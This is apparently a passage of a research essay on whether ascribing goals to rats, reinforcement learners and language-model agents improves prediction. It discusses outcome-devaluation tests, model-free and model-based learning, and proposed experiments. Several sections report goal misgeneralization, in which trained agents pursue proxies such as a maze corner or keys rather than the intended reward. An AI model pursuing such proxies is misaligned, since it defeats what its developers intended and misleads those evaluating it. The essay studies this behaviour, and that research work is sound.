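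Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in the title of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the companion test also failed to show the change. Training may not produce such habits in people as readily as in rats, or the tests may be poor at detecting them. De Wit and colleagues also point out that most of these tasks measure only the balance between habitual and goal-directed control. If patients with a compulsive disorder keep responding for a worthless outcome, they may have strong habits or a weak ability to act on their goals.

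### Two predictions from the same presses

The goal of getting pellets and the rule "it presses when the lever is there" fitted the rats' training equally well. They gave different predictions about whether a rat that no longer liked pellets would keep pressing a lever that no longer produced them. For rats trained with 100 rewards in Adams's experiment, the goal gave the right prediction and the rule gave the wrong one, so ascribing the goal had predictive surplus over that rule. For rats trained with 500 rewards, the rule predicted better. Watching the rats press for longer would have been a poor way to choose between the descriptions, since a rat that keeps pressing for 500 rewards might easily look more determined to get them.

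A better rule, such as "the animal presses less if the pellet that pressing used to produce now disgusts it", predicts the result after 100 rewards. But it does so only by referring to what the action produces and what that outcome is now worth to the animal. Dickinson and Balleine use the same two criteria to define a goal-directed action, so the new rule is hardly an alternative to ascribing a goal.

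An observer can predict a rat's behavior better by choosing a description to suit the conditions than by always using the same one. The amount and spacing of training, the schedule, the number of actions and the rat's experience of the food all help to predict whether it will act on the outcome's current value. An observer who assumed that the amount of training affects people as it does rats would have been wrong in all five of de Wit and colleagues' experiments.

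## What happens when reinforcement learners face the same test?

Researchers can't directly observe how a rat chooses between levers, but they can write a program that chooses in a known way and work out what it will do after devaluation. Daw, Niv and Dayan did this in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) to explain the rat experiments, comparing two ways of choosing. In caching, a model-free method of reinforcement learning, the learner stores one number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow. In tree search, a model-based method, the learner stores where each action leads and what each outcome is worth, and works out the consequences each time it chooses.

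### Two levers

Suppose that pressing lever A earns a pellet worth 1 and pressing lever B earns sugar worth 0.8. A caching learner keeps a value Q for each lever and moves it part of the way towards each reward it receives:

new Q = old Q + η (reward − old Q).

If η is 0.1 and both values start at 0, then after 50 presses of each lever Q is 0.995 for A and 0.796 for B, so the learner prefers A.

Experimenters now take the levers away and make pellets worthless to the learner. It hasn't pressed anything, so neither stored value changes, and when the levers return it still picks A. It may even have learned that pellets are now worth 0. As Daw and colleagues point out, both kinds of learner can discover this by experience, but a caching learner doesn't use the information when it chooses a lever. A tree-search learner looks up that A leads to pellets, worth 0, and B leads to sugar, worth 0.8,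 so it picks B.

The experimenters also have to decide whether to leave learning on during the test. The test delivers no food, so with learning on, each press of A lowers the caching learner's value for A, from 0.995 to 0.895, then 0.806, then 0.725. After three presses it switches to B. It would have switched at the same point if pellets had kept their value, so devaluation did not cause the switch. The experimenters can avoid attributing the switch to devaluation by turning learning off, or by comparing the learner with a copy whose pellets are still worth 1.

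Ascribing to the caching learner the goal of getting valuable food predicts the wrong lever, but describing it as picking the lever with the higher stored number predicts its choice correctly. For the tree-search learner, ascribing the goal and describing the program both predict the right lever. However, the description of the program includes where each lever leads and what the food is now worth, which are the belief and the desire in Dickinson and Balleine's definition of a goal-directed action.

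### Why rats might use both

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has a controller of each kind and relies on whichever has the more certain estimate. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience, because one new observation immediately affects the value of every action that leads up to it, while caching passes that information back more slowly. But each step of tree search adds some error, which using a stored value avoids. Daw and colleagues also assume that the world may change, so old experience gradually loses its relevance and neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain.

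In their simulation of a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray, tree search controlled the lever press early in training, and devaluation reduced pressing. With more training, caching took over and devaluation no longer affected pressing. Tree search kept control of entering the tray, because that action is one step closer to the food and takes less calculation. It also kept control of the lever press when the simulated rat had two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience was then spread over more possibilities.

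These results agree with Adams's overtrained rats and with Colwill and Rescorla's rats that learned several actions. But Daw and colleagues designed the model with such findings in mind, and aimed to reproduce the pattern without fitting the numbers. A better test is their prediction about rats that keep pressing for a devalued food until they taste it again. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste changes behavior by making the tree-search controller more certain, so that it overrides the cache, and not by teaching the rats that they dislike the food. If they are right, rats with damage that disables caching should stop pressing without tasting the food again.

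Here, ascribing a goal works within one range of conditions, and the theory explains why the range ends where it does. An observer who knows only that a rat wants food can't work out from that where the range ends.

### Storing where actions lead

A learner can pass the devaluation test without searching a tree. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review a method that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, the successor representation. For each state s and each possible later state s′, the learner stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to s′ that it expects when it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. It stores what each state is worth separately, as R(s′), and combines the two when it chooses:

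V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose lever A opens a left-hand passage to the pellets and lever B opens a right-hand passage to the sugar. Ignoring the discount for later visits, the entries for pressing A are 1 for the left passage, 1 for pellets and 0 for everything else. The passages themselves carry no reward, so when the reward for pellets falls from 1 to 0, the value of A also falls from 1 to 0, and the learner picks B. As *Reward Bases* explains, a learner that stores M can recompute its values immediately after any change in the rewards.

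The learner fails if the links change. Suppose pellets are worth 1 again, and the experimenters swap the foods, so that the left passage leads to sugar and the right passage to pellets. They let the learner discover this by placing it directly in each passage, but keep it away from the levers. It corrects its entries for the passages. But it hasn't pressed lever A since the swap, so its entries for A still include a visit to the pellets. It therefore picks A and ends up with sugar.

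| Learner | Choice when pellets become worthless | Choice when the foods are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | B (right) | A (wrong) |
| Tree search | B (right) | B (right) |

After the swap, the successor learner picks lever A, as if it still expected the left passage to lead to pellets. But if the experimenters let it choose between the passages themselves, it picks the right-hand one, as if it knew about the swap. We can predict both choices from what the learner stores, but not from its goals and any single consistent belief about the left passage.

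The learner can acquire M with the same kind of step-by-step updates a caching learner uses for its values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes on this basis that computations much like model-free ones may produce choices that look model-based. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it dislikes could therefore be using stored expectations, and the standard devaluation test wouldn't reveal this.

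### Which method do people use?

Psychologists have used the difference between the two changes to study how people choose. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the basic design. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each sequence followed by a different reward. Later they see the sequences again without the first pictures, and with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. They then say which first picture they prefer.

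A learner using tree search would revise its preference equally after both changes, and one using caching would revise it after neither. A learner using only the successor representation would revise it only when the rewards changed places. Psychologists tested 58 people on 20 short games each. The participants revised their preferences after both changes, but more when the rewards had moved, and they took longer to answer when the links had moved. None of the three methods alone predicts these results, but a mixture of tree search and the successor representation fitted them.

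People might also search a tree but be slower to learn links than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated learner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. A second experiment helps to test this explanation by changing only a reward. People moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards, and then a large new reward appeared in a room that hadn't been worth visiting. This changed the best way to go from a middle room, and therefore from the first room. Slow learning of links shouldn't have been a handicap here, but expectations stored for the first room would still reflect the old route out of the middle room.

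Fewer people switched their first choice than after an ordinary change in rewards, and the number who switched did not differ significantly from the condition in which the links had changed. This is evidence against the explanation that people are slow to learn links. It also shows that people's sensitivity to an outcome's value is a matter of degree and depends on what else has to change in the route to that outcome.

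### When the test can't work

Most agents tested for goal misgeneralization are neural networks with fixed weights. If such a network has no memory and its observation is the same before and after devaluation, its policy gives each action the same probability both times, so it can't respond to the devaluation, whatever it was pursuing. This is true even of a network that plans, because it would plan from the same input. Continued pursuit of a devalued outcome is evidence of habit only if the agent could have received information that the outcome had lost its value.

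One way to provide the information is to make the value observable, like the battery level in the seven-by-five room. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, note that agents built to pursue many goals usually receive the goal as an input. Their own agent uses one network for both habitual and goal-directed behaviour. In habitual mode, the network receives a short list of random numbers, which they call an intention. In goal-directed mode, the network stays fixed while the agent searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to a requested observation. It can therefore pursue goals it wasn't trained to achieve. But the experimenter supplies the goal, so success in this mode doesn't show what outcome, if any, the agent's habitual behaviour was for.

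An agent with a memory can also learn the new value during an episode. Shah and colleagues' agent among the coloured spheres observed its own rewards and still followed the anti-expert. This test was harsher than Adams's because the penalties arrived while the agent was following. For a proper devaluation test, the agent would have to learn without a partner that wrong spheres brought penalties, and then meet the anti-expert for the first time.

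The remaining option is to let the weights change in a separate phase without the action. This works only if the agent's choices depend on what the phase changes. An agent like the one that played CoinRun has an actor and a separate critic. If experimenters hand it worthless pellets, the critic can learn that pellets are worth 0, but the actor will press the lever as before because it made no choice that training could discourage. If the actor and critic share part of their network, training the critic may also change the actor's choices, but not necessarily in ways related to pellets. A comparison like Rescorla's helps distinguish devaluation from general disturbance, because disturbance should affect both levers, while devaluation should make the agent choose one of them less.

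Many learners store earlier experiences and train on them again later. This replay can also make a caching learner look like a tree-search learner to someone who doesn't know about it. Suppose the caching learner replays "I pressed A and a pellet appeared" after the pellets have become worthless, and looks up the pellet's current value instead of the reward it recorded at the time. Three replays reduce its value for A from 0.995 to 0.725, below its value for B. It then picks B at its first opportunity, although it stores no links and doesn't look ahead when it chooses.

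### The two-step task

Much of the research on planning in people uses a task in which values change continually. In a simple version, option 1 leads to state X 70% of the time and state Y 30% of the time, and option 2 has the opposite odds. The chance of a reward in each state drifts over time.

Suppose a learner chooses option 1, lands in Y by chance and receives a reward. A simple caching learner becomes more likely to choose option 1 again, because a reward followed it. A planner instead raises its estimate of the chance of reward in Y. If that estimate is now 0.8, and its estimate for X is 0.4, option 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.52, and option 2 is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.68, so the planner switches to option 2.

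In "Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System" (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a task of this kind. They used a model-free method and gave the network its previous action and reward as inputs. After they froze its weights, its choices followed the planner's pattern. A frozen policy can therefore respond to changes in value if its memory carries the necessary information between choices.

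But the pattern doesn't prove that the network plans. Akam, Costa and Dayan had argued in "Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?" (2015) that a learner can produce it by treating the last result as a cue. The learner needs only four responses. It chooses option 2 after a reward in Y or no reward in X, and option 1 after a reward in X or no reward in Y. Each response can be a habit that training has strengthened, so the learner doesn't have to calculate where the options lead.

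Experimenters could try to separate the two explanations by reversing the links, so that option 1 now usually leads to Y. After a reward in Y, a learner with the four habits would still choose option 2, while a planner that had noticed the reversal would choose option 1. But if the links had never changed in training, a network might plan with a fixed model of them that it can't update, and it would then also choose option 2. Training the network to cope with reversals would remove this problem, but would also let it learn more habits, one set for each arrangement of the links.

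### Are habits stored values?

In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (2026), Bao, Yang and colleagues observe that computational theories typically equate habits with model-free learning, as Daw and colleagues do. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig question this in "Habits without Values" (2019), proposing that an animal forms a habit by repeating an action in a situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. A stored value isn't a habit in this sense, because it depends on past rewards.

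Bao and colleagues use a formula inspired by Miller's work to control simulated people in a virtual home. Each possible action has a goal value Q, which the system estimates by imagining the consequences, and a habit strength H. The system chooses the action with the highest total

U = w Q + (1 − w) H,

where w is the weight on goals. (Stress, tiredness and mental effort lower w.)

After devaluation, Q is 0 for lever A and 0.8 for lever B. Suppose long practice has given A a habit strength of 0.9 and B one of 0.2. If w is 0.7, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.62, so the agent picks B. If w is 0.3, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.38, so it picks A. The agent has the same goal values in both cases and has correctly calculated that A leads to something worthless, but it fails at the lower w because habit counts for more.

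The two accounts of habit differ more clearly once the lever delivers worthless pellets again. If a habit is a stored value, each press lowers that value, whereas a habit that grows by repetition gets stronger with each press until something else stops the agent from pressing. Adams's overtrained rats did press less when the disliked pellets returned. The stored-value account predicts this directly, while on Miller and colleagues' account some goal-directed control must have intervened. So saying only that an agent acts "out of habit" doesn't predict what it will do when it meets the consequences.

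### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose running a devaluation experiment on an AI agent to study compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had learned were now worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Schulz and Scheuber want to test whether weak goal-directed control or excess habit is enough to produce the same pattern in a machine.

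In the proposed experiment, an agent would learn by reward to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenters would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. Telling the agent makes the value part of its input, so even a model with frozen weights could respond to the change.

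The two accounts give different predictions about an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and extended training | Keeps responding after both | Keeps responding only after extended training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knowledge impaired | Knowledge intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Still keeps responding | Becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again |

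Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to silencing the pathway. Simple tasks have many possible solutions, so it is hard to tell from the agent's responses alone how it chooses. A language model could also produce the excess-habit pattern in the other two tests because its training text describes it. To check for this, they propose having independent models forecast the results. Silencing changes the network but not the input, so training on text about habits wouldn't explain a change in the agent's responses.

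However, the experimenters can silence the pathway only if the agent's habits and its goal-directed control are separable inside the network. This may be hard to establish, since even after Mini and colleagues edited a maze network, it was unclear whether the cheese channels were part of a goal or of the mouse's vision. If the components aren't separable, Schulz and Scheuber would skip the silencing test and rely on any behavioural results that the forecasts failed to predict.

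They also set aside the idea that repeating an action is enough to strengthen it, because that idea predicts the same results as excess habit in all three tests. Delivering the worthless outcome again might distinguish the two explanations, but it would let the agent learn during the test.

### Devaluing a proxy

Schulz and Scheuber's design devalues the outcome the agent earned in training. To find out whether an agent pursues a proxy goal, researchers would have to devalue the proxy and leave the intended outcome unchanged. For a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in the top-right corner, they would penalize the mouse for entering the corner while still rewarding it for reaching the cheese.

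A memoryless mouse with frozen weights couldn't respond to this, so the researchers would need to train a new one. It could first learn, in open rooms without cheese, that it is penalized for entering any area under a red light and that areas without the light are safe. It would separately learn to solve mazes with no lights and the cheese always in the corner. To test it, the researchers would put the cheese elsewhere, shine the red light on the corner, and record which way the mouse turns where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

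If the mouse pursues the corner because it values reaching it, it should turn towards the corner less often when the corner is lit than in the same maze with the light off. The rule "move up and to the right" predicts no difference. The researchers would need to measure the turn some distance from the corner, because the mouse has already learned to avoid lit areas when it is next to them, and a mouse that stopped at the edge of the light would only be repeating that response. They would also need to light an equally distant area that the mouse has no reason to visit. If the mouse then turned away from the corner just as often, the light would merely have disturbed it.

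## Does one proxy goal explain an agent's behaviour across unrelated shifts?

Shining a red light on the corner would test one proxy goal in one kind of maze. Ascribing a goal to the mouse implies more, because an agent that pursues an outcome should keep pursuing it after other changes too. A proxy goal inferred from behaviour under one shift should therefore predict the agent's choices under another, even if the shifts share no surface features such as colours, shapes or positions on the screen.

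Suppose researchers move the cheese, and the mouse still runs to the top-right corner. They infer that its proxy goal is to reach that corner. After checking in other mazes that the mouse knows how tunnels work, they put it in a maze with a tunnel that runs from near the bottom left to the top right. If the tunnel is the quickest way to the corner, the proxy goal predicts that the mouse will go down and left to the tunnel's entrance. The rule "move up and to the right" also fits the first result, but it predicts that the mouse will ignore the tunnel.

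### One proxy or a new one each time

This question applies the test for an intervening variable to a policy. The shifts are the causes, the agent's choices are the behaviours, and the proxy is the single quantity that connects them. Like thirst in Miller's example, the proxy is informative because it rules out some combinations of results.

Suppose an agent must choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape in each of five shifts. There are 32 possible patterns of choices. An agent with one fixed preference can produce only two of them, all colour or all shape, so an observer who has seen one choice can predict the other four. If the observer may name a new proxy after each shift, all 32 patterns fit, and the observer can't use earlier choices to predict the next one.

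An observer can still reasonably revise a proxy goal after a surprise, as happened when "move right" replaced "move to the wall" after the CoinRun agent walked through the end wall. But the new proxy predicts something only if the observer applies it to a further shift.

### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues report three other experiments in which agents followed a proxy. The first is the corner maze, where a mouse that had always found the cheese at the top right kept going there after they moved the cheese. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region at the top right, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. This made the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the mice still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. (They didn't always ignore the cheese, as Mini and colleagues found with one of these mice.)

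Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence training must include to remove such a proxy. In their version of the corner maze, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of training mazes. In another maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. Separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of training mazes was enough to prevent the failure there. Knowing that a mouse might learn a proxy would not have helped anyone predict this tenfold difference.

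The cheese was also placed in 122 positions in a single maze. Mice that had seen more contrary examples in training reached it in more of these positions. Between the two extremes, neither "it wants the corner" nor "it wants the cheese" predicts what a mouse will do unless we also know where the cheese is.

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line was in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't find it by learning a fixed position. They then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. The goal of reaching yellow things and the rule "it moves towards yellow" fit this result equally well.

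The remaining agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons at the top right of the screen, which showed the keys it already held.

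The agent may have the goal of collecting keys and mistake the icons for more keys. Or the network may have learned to move towards anything that looks like a key, including the icons. An observer who had inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour in the maze would have expected it to leave the icons alone, since it already had those keys. To keep ascribing that goal, they would have to add the mistaken belief afterwards. The second explanation fits the result without this addition, but neither explains why the agent chased the icons only occasionally.

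Each of these agents was trained separately and tested mainly under its own shift, so the experiments can't show whether a proxy goal inferred from one shift also explains the same agent's behaviour under an unrelated one.

### Choosing the tests

A single shift usually leaves several proxies that could explain the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides that difficulty into two kinds.

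Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can create the same incentives. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't affect predictions. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, which, like Ng and Russell's zero reward, fits any behaviour.

Experimental unidentifiability is more serious for prediction. It arises when two reward functions fit all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In the training mazes, for instance, "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" both fit what the agent does. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square, x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, that it can pass through on the way. Moving the walls can show that y matters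 too. A further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen environments can remove this ambiguity if the experimenter can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first gives the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another. One environment can compare many pairs of states at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, the experimenter needs seven environments to find the best and another seven to find the worst.

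In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state's value is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Each new environment halves the range of possible values for every state, so seven more are enough to find them all to within 1%, which brings the total to about 21. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error.

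Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. When the experimenter picked each maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, this error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for randomly generated mazes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve ambiguity about the reward function, and aims to generalize to new tasks.

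These results assume that the agent acts optimally, knows how each maze works and has the same reward function in all of them. Bellot and colleagues showed how much uncertainty can remain when an observer doesn't know what the agent believes about a new environment. We also can't assume that a trained network has one fixed reward function, because a test across shifts is meant to determine whether it does.

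Amin and Singh's method could also help test whether an agent has a single proxy goal. If a network responded to each maze in an unrelated way, the results might eventually rule out every reward function except a constant one, which predicts nothing. That would be evidence against a single proxy. But an agent that had a single proxy and made a few mistakes could produce the same result, so researchers would need to allow for errors.

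### The same training with a different seed

Even if researchers identify one agent's proxy correctly, another agent with the same training may have a different one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to study the choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

They first found that, in the original experiment, shrinking the maze image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent often couldn't see the line, so its preference for the gem is weaker evidence that it follows colour than the figure of 89% suggests.

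Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes and objects whose shapes remained visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set each network's initial weights and training mazes. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

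Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many of them preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained just as capable of reaching an object. An observer who had seen only the first result might have inferred that the agents followed colour, predicted that they would prefer the gem again, and been wrong about many of them.

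The researchers' explanation depends on how the agents receive colour. Each image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent could learn to detect the yellow line through either of those channels. In the red channel, the yellow gem stands out and the green line doesn't. In the green channel both stand out, and the agent might prefer the line because its shape is familiar. "It pursues yellow" describes the objects as people see them, and this led to the wrong prediction for many agents.

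To check the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and tested whether the strength of each agent's preference for a green line over a red one predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. It did, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), though they had expected a stronger relationship. But both tests included a red line, and both depended on which colours the agent detected, so a description of the channel each agent uses predicts the relationship without mentioning a goal.

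The channel explanation is also incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible only in the red channel. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

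They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 different pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A forecast based on the other 511 would have been wrong about this agent. The researchers used these results mainly to look for unusual agents, not to predict each agent's choices in one test from its choices in the others.

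### Predicting one shift from another

Sober's test requires a hidden state that varies while the situation stays the same. A single frozen network usually has no such state, but retraining with different seeds provides one. If the same proxy goal affects an agent's choices under two unrelated shifts, agents that behave differently from each other under one shift should also tend to do so under the other.

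Suppose researchers train 100 agents to find a yellow line in mazes and a blue ring in open fields, changing only the seed. In the maze test, each agent chooses between a yellow gem and a red line. In the field test, it chooses between a blue cross and a green ring. The two tests share no colours, shapes or surroundings, but in both of them the agent can follow either colour or shape. Imagine these results:

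| Choice in the maze test | Agents | Follow colour in the field test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Shape | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All agents | 100 | 78 | 78% |

Without the maze test, we would forecast a 78% chance that any given agent follows colour in the field. The maze test raises that forecast to 90% for agents that followed colour there and lowers it to 50% for those that followed shape. If the two choices were unrelated, about 55 of the 70 agents that followed colour in the maze would be expected to follow it again in the field, instead of 63.

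Counting only correct guesses would hide this improvement. Guessing "colour" for every agent is right 78 times. An observer using the maze results would still guess "colour" for the 70 and be right 63 times, and could expect to be right about 15 of the other 30, which again makes 78. But the new forecasts score about 9.1 nats better in total, which means they make the observed results roughly 9,000 times as probable as the single forecast of 78% does. The researchers should estimate the percentages from one set of agents and score them on another, because using the same agents for both would make the forecasts look better than they are.

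The method works only if the agents behave differently from one another. If all 100 followed colour in both tests, the maze test couldn't improve the forecast for any of them, even if a single proxy explained every choice. A correlation also wouldn't show what the shared variable is, as Andrews objected to Sober. Here it could be a goal or just a tendency to recognize targets by colour.

### Comparisons across tests

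Brown and Young come closest to a general method for predicting what agents will prefer. Besides fitting scores to choices, they built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, training an agent to reach one object raises the value of other objects according to how similar their features are. They fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

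Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent, so an observer can't assume that agents usually follow colour. Brown and Young used only one seed for each course of training, and all their tests were choices between two objects in a maze. They varied the objects widely, including colours and shapes that were new to the agents, but didn't test whether the same preferences predict behaviour in a different kind of task.

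*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) compares retrained image models across several shifts in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with correct answers. The researchers trained each model configuration with five seeds and tested the resulting networks on three unfamiliar sets of images. For two of the configurations, one or two seeds did much worse than the others on all three sets. The networks had started from identical weights and differed only in the order in which they saw the training examples, so something they learned, or failed to learn, seems to have affected all three tests. In the other configurations, no such gap appeared across all three sets.

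The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that were trained with different random seeds and then tested on several "stress tests", some of which added spelling errors or meaningless phrases to the text. Results on different tests were usually only weakly correlated, except for some pairs meant to test the same tendency. If reinforcement learners are similar, a proxy goal inferred under one shift may predict behaviour only under closely related shifts. However, these tests measured accuracy, which can vary for reasons unrelated to any goal.

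The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests training a few hundred copies of an agent and analysing how their solutions differ, but its writers had no time to do this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained enough copies for such an analysis, but their tests all involved similar objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three different environments and trained agents with several seeds, but tested each agent only on the shift for its own environment. None of these studies tests whether the proxy inferred for an agent under one shift predicts that agent's choices under an unrelated one.

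Researchers could do this with mice trained in mazes where the cheese always lies on a dish. Before the test, they would teach the mice that a blue button opens a blue door and a red button opens a red door, in mazes where the reward is a bell behind one of the doors. They would then separate the cheese from the dish in an ordinary maze and record whether each mouse goes to the cheese or the dish. Finally, they would put the dish behind one door and the cheese behind the other, with both buttons at the far end of the maze, and swap the doors between trials.

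Each mouse's earlier choice would predict which button it presses. A mouse that had gone to the dish should press the blue button when the dish is behind the blue door and the red button when it is behind the red door. The rule "it moves towards the dish" predicts that the mouse will stand at the door, and "it presses buttons when it sees doors" doesn't predict which one it will press. If the mice that had gone to the dish pressed the button for the dish's door no more often than those that had gone to the cheese, the proxy inferred from the ordinary maze would add no predictive power in the new one.

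## Do goal ascriptions to language-model agents predict more than extrapolation from text?

The agents in these mazes and games learned only from their actions and the results. A language-model agent has also learned from text, because its developers first trained the model to predict the next word in much of what people have published. That text is full of people pursuing goals. They go around roadblocks, try another key when the first one sticks, and give up on prizes that have lost their value. So when a language-model agent gets past an obstacle, it may either be pursuing the outcome or doing what its training text makes likely for someone in that situation.

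Extrapolation from text is a stronger alternative to goal ascription than "it moves towards yellow". It can predict detours, replanning and even sensitivity to devaluation, since text about people who want things describes all of these. But it can also be made to fit almost any result, because someone can claim afterwards that the training text made that result likely. A fair comparison needs a way to work out, before the test, which behaviour the training text makes likely.

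### Asking other models to forecast the result

Schulz and Scheuber propose such a method. Their main example is an experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people when it was given only the questionnaire. It scored in the high range after reading about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, and its score fell partway when a written relaxation exercise followed the story. Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the fall to the exercise. But the published text that language models learn from includes questionnaires, clinical textbooks and first-person reports, so GPT-4 might just have given the answers that usually follow such a story.

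To measure how much the input alone predicts, Schulz and Scheuber show it to other language models, tell them what the experiment will record, and ask them to forecast the result. They require at least two forecasting models from developers other than the subject's. Each makes one forecast for a person who has read the input and one for a model that has read it, under several wordings. The researchers decide in advance how close a forecast must be to count as a match, and they repeat the experiment to see how much its results vary by chance.

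A copy of the model being studied would be a poor choice of forecaster, because a correct forecast might be only the same weights' output on a reworded question, and a wrong one might be due to models being bad at predicting their own behaviour.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the method on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all said they didn't know the study. When asked what a person would score, the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts, but they did not reproduce the score in each condition. When the researchers reran the experiment on these three models and GPT-4o, the rise and fall appeared in all four.

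The forecasts missed two results. In the original study, scores had also fallen after a supposedly neutral vacuum-cleaner manual, but this fall did not reappear in the new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber don't count this larger fall as evidence that the model was in an anxious state, because a forecast can also be wrong due to the forecasting model itself, such as how its developers fine-tuned it. They regard the fall as a good starting point for examining the model's internals.

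The same method could test a goal ascription. The forecast is an extrapolation description that the researchers fix before the test, so we can score the goal ascription against it. Suppose an agent presses a button to open a door in 18 of 20 independent trials. If the forecasting models assigned each press a probability of 0.7 and the goal ascription assigned it 0.9, the goal ascription's log-likelihood would be about 2.3 nats higher, which is odds of about 10 to 1 in its favor. If the forecasting models had also assigned 0.9, ascribing a goal to this particular agent would have added nothing to the prediction.

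But a match would not show that goals are useless for prediction. In predicting what a hungry man will do outside a locked bakery, a forecasting model may well use the inference that he wants bread. Given the forecast, we need not ascribe the goal to the agent under test, but the forecasting model may have used the idea of a goal to produce it.

Schulz and Scheuber have tried the method on only one published result, and they acknowledge that no one has measured how often it would reject a genuine match.

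### Telling an untrained copy

A forecaster can read an agent's prompt but not the changes that training made to the agent's weights. For these changes, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the same model before the training, with the training examples or a written account of the training history in its context.

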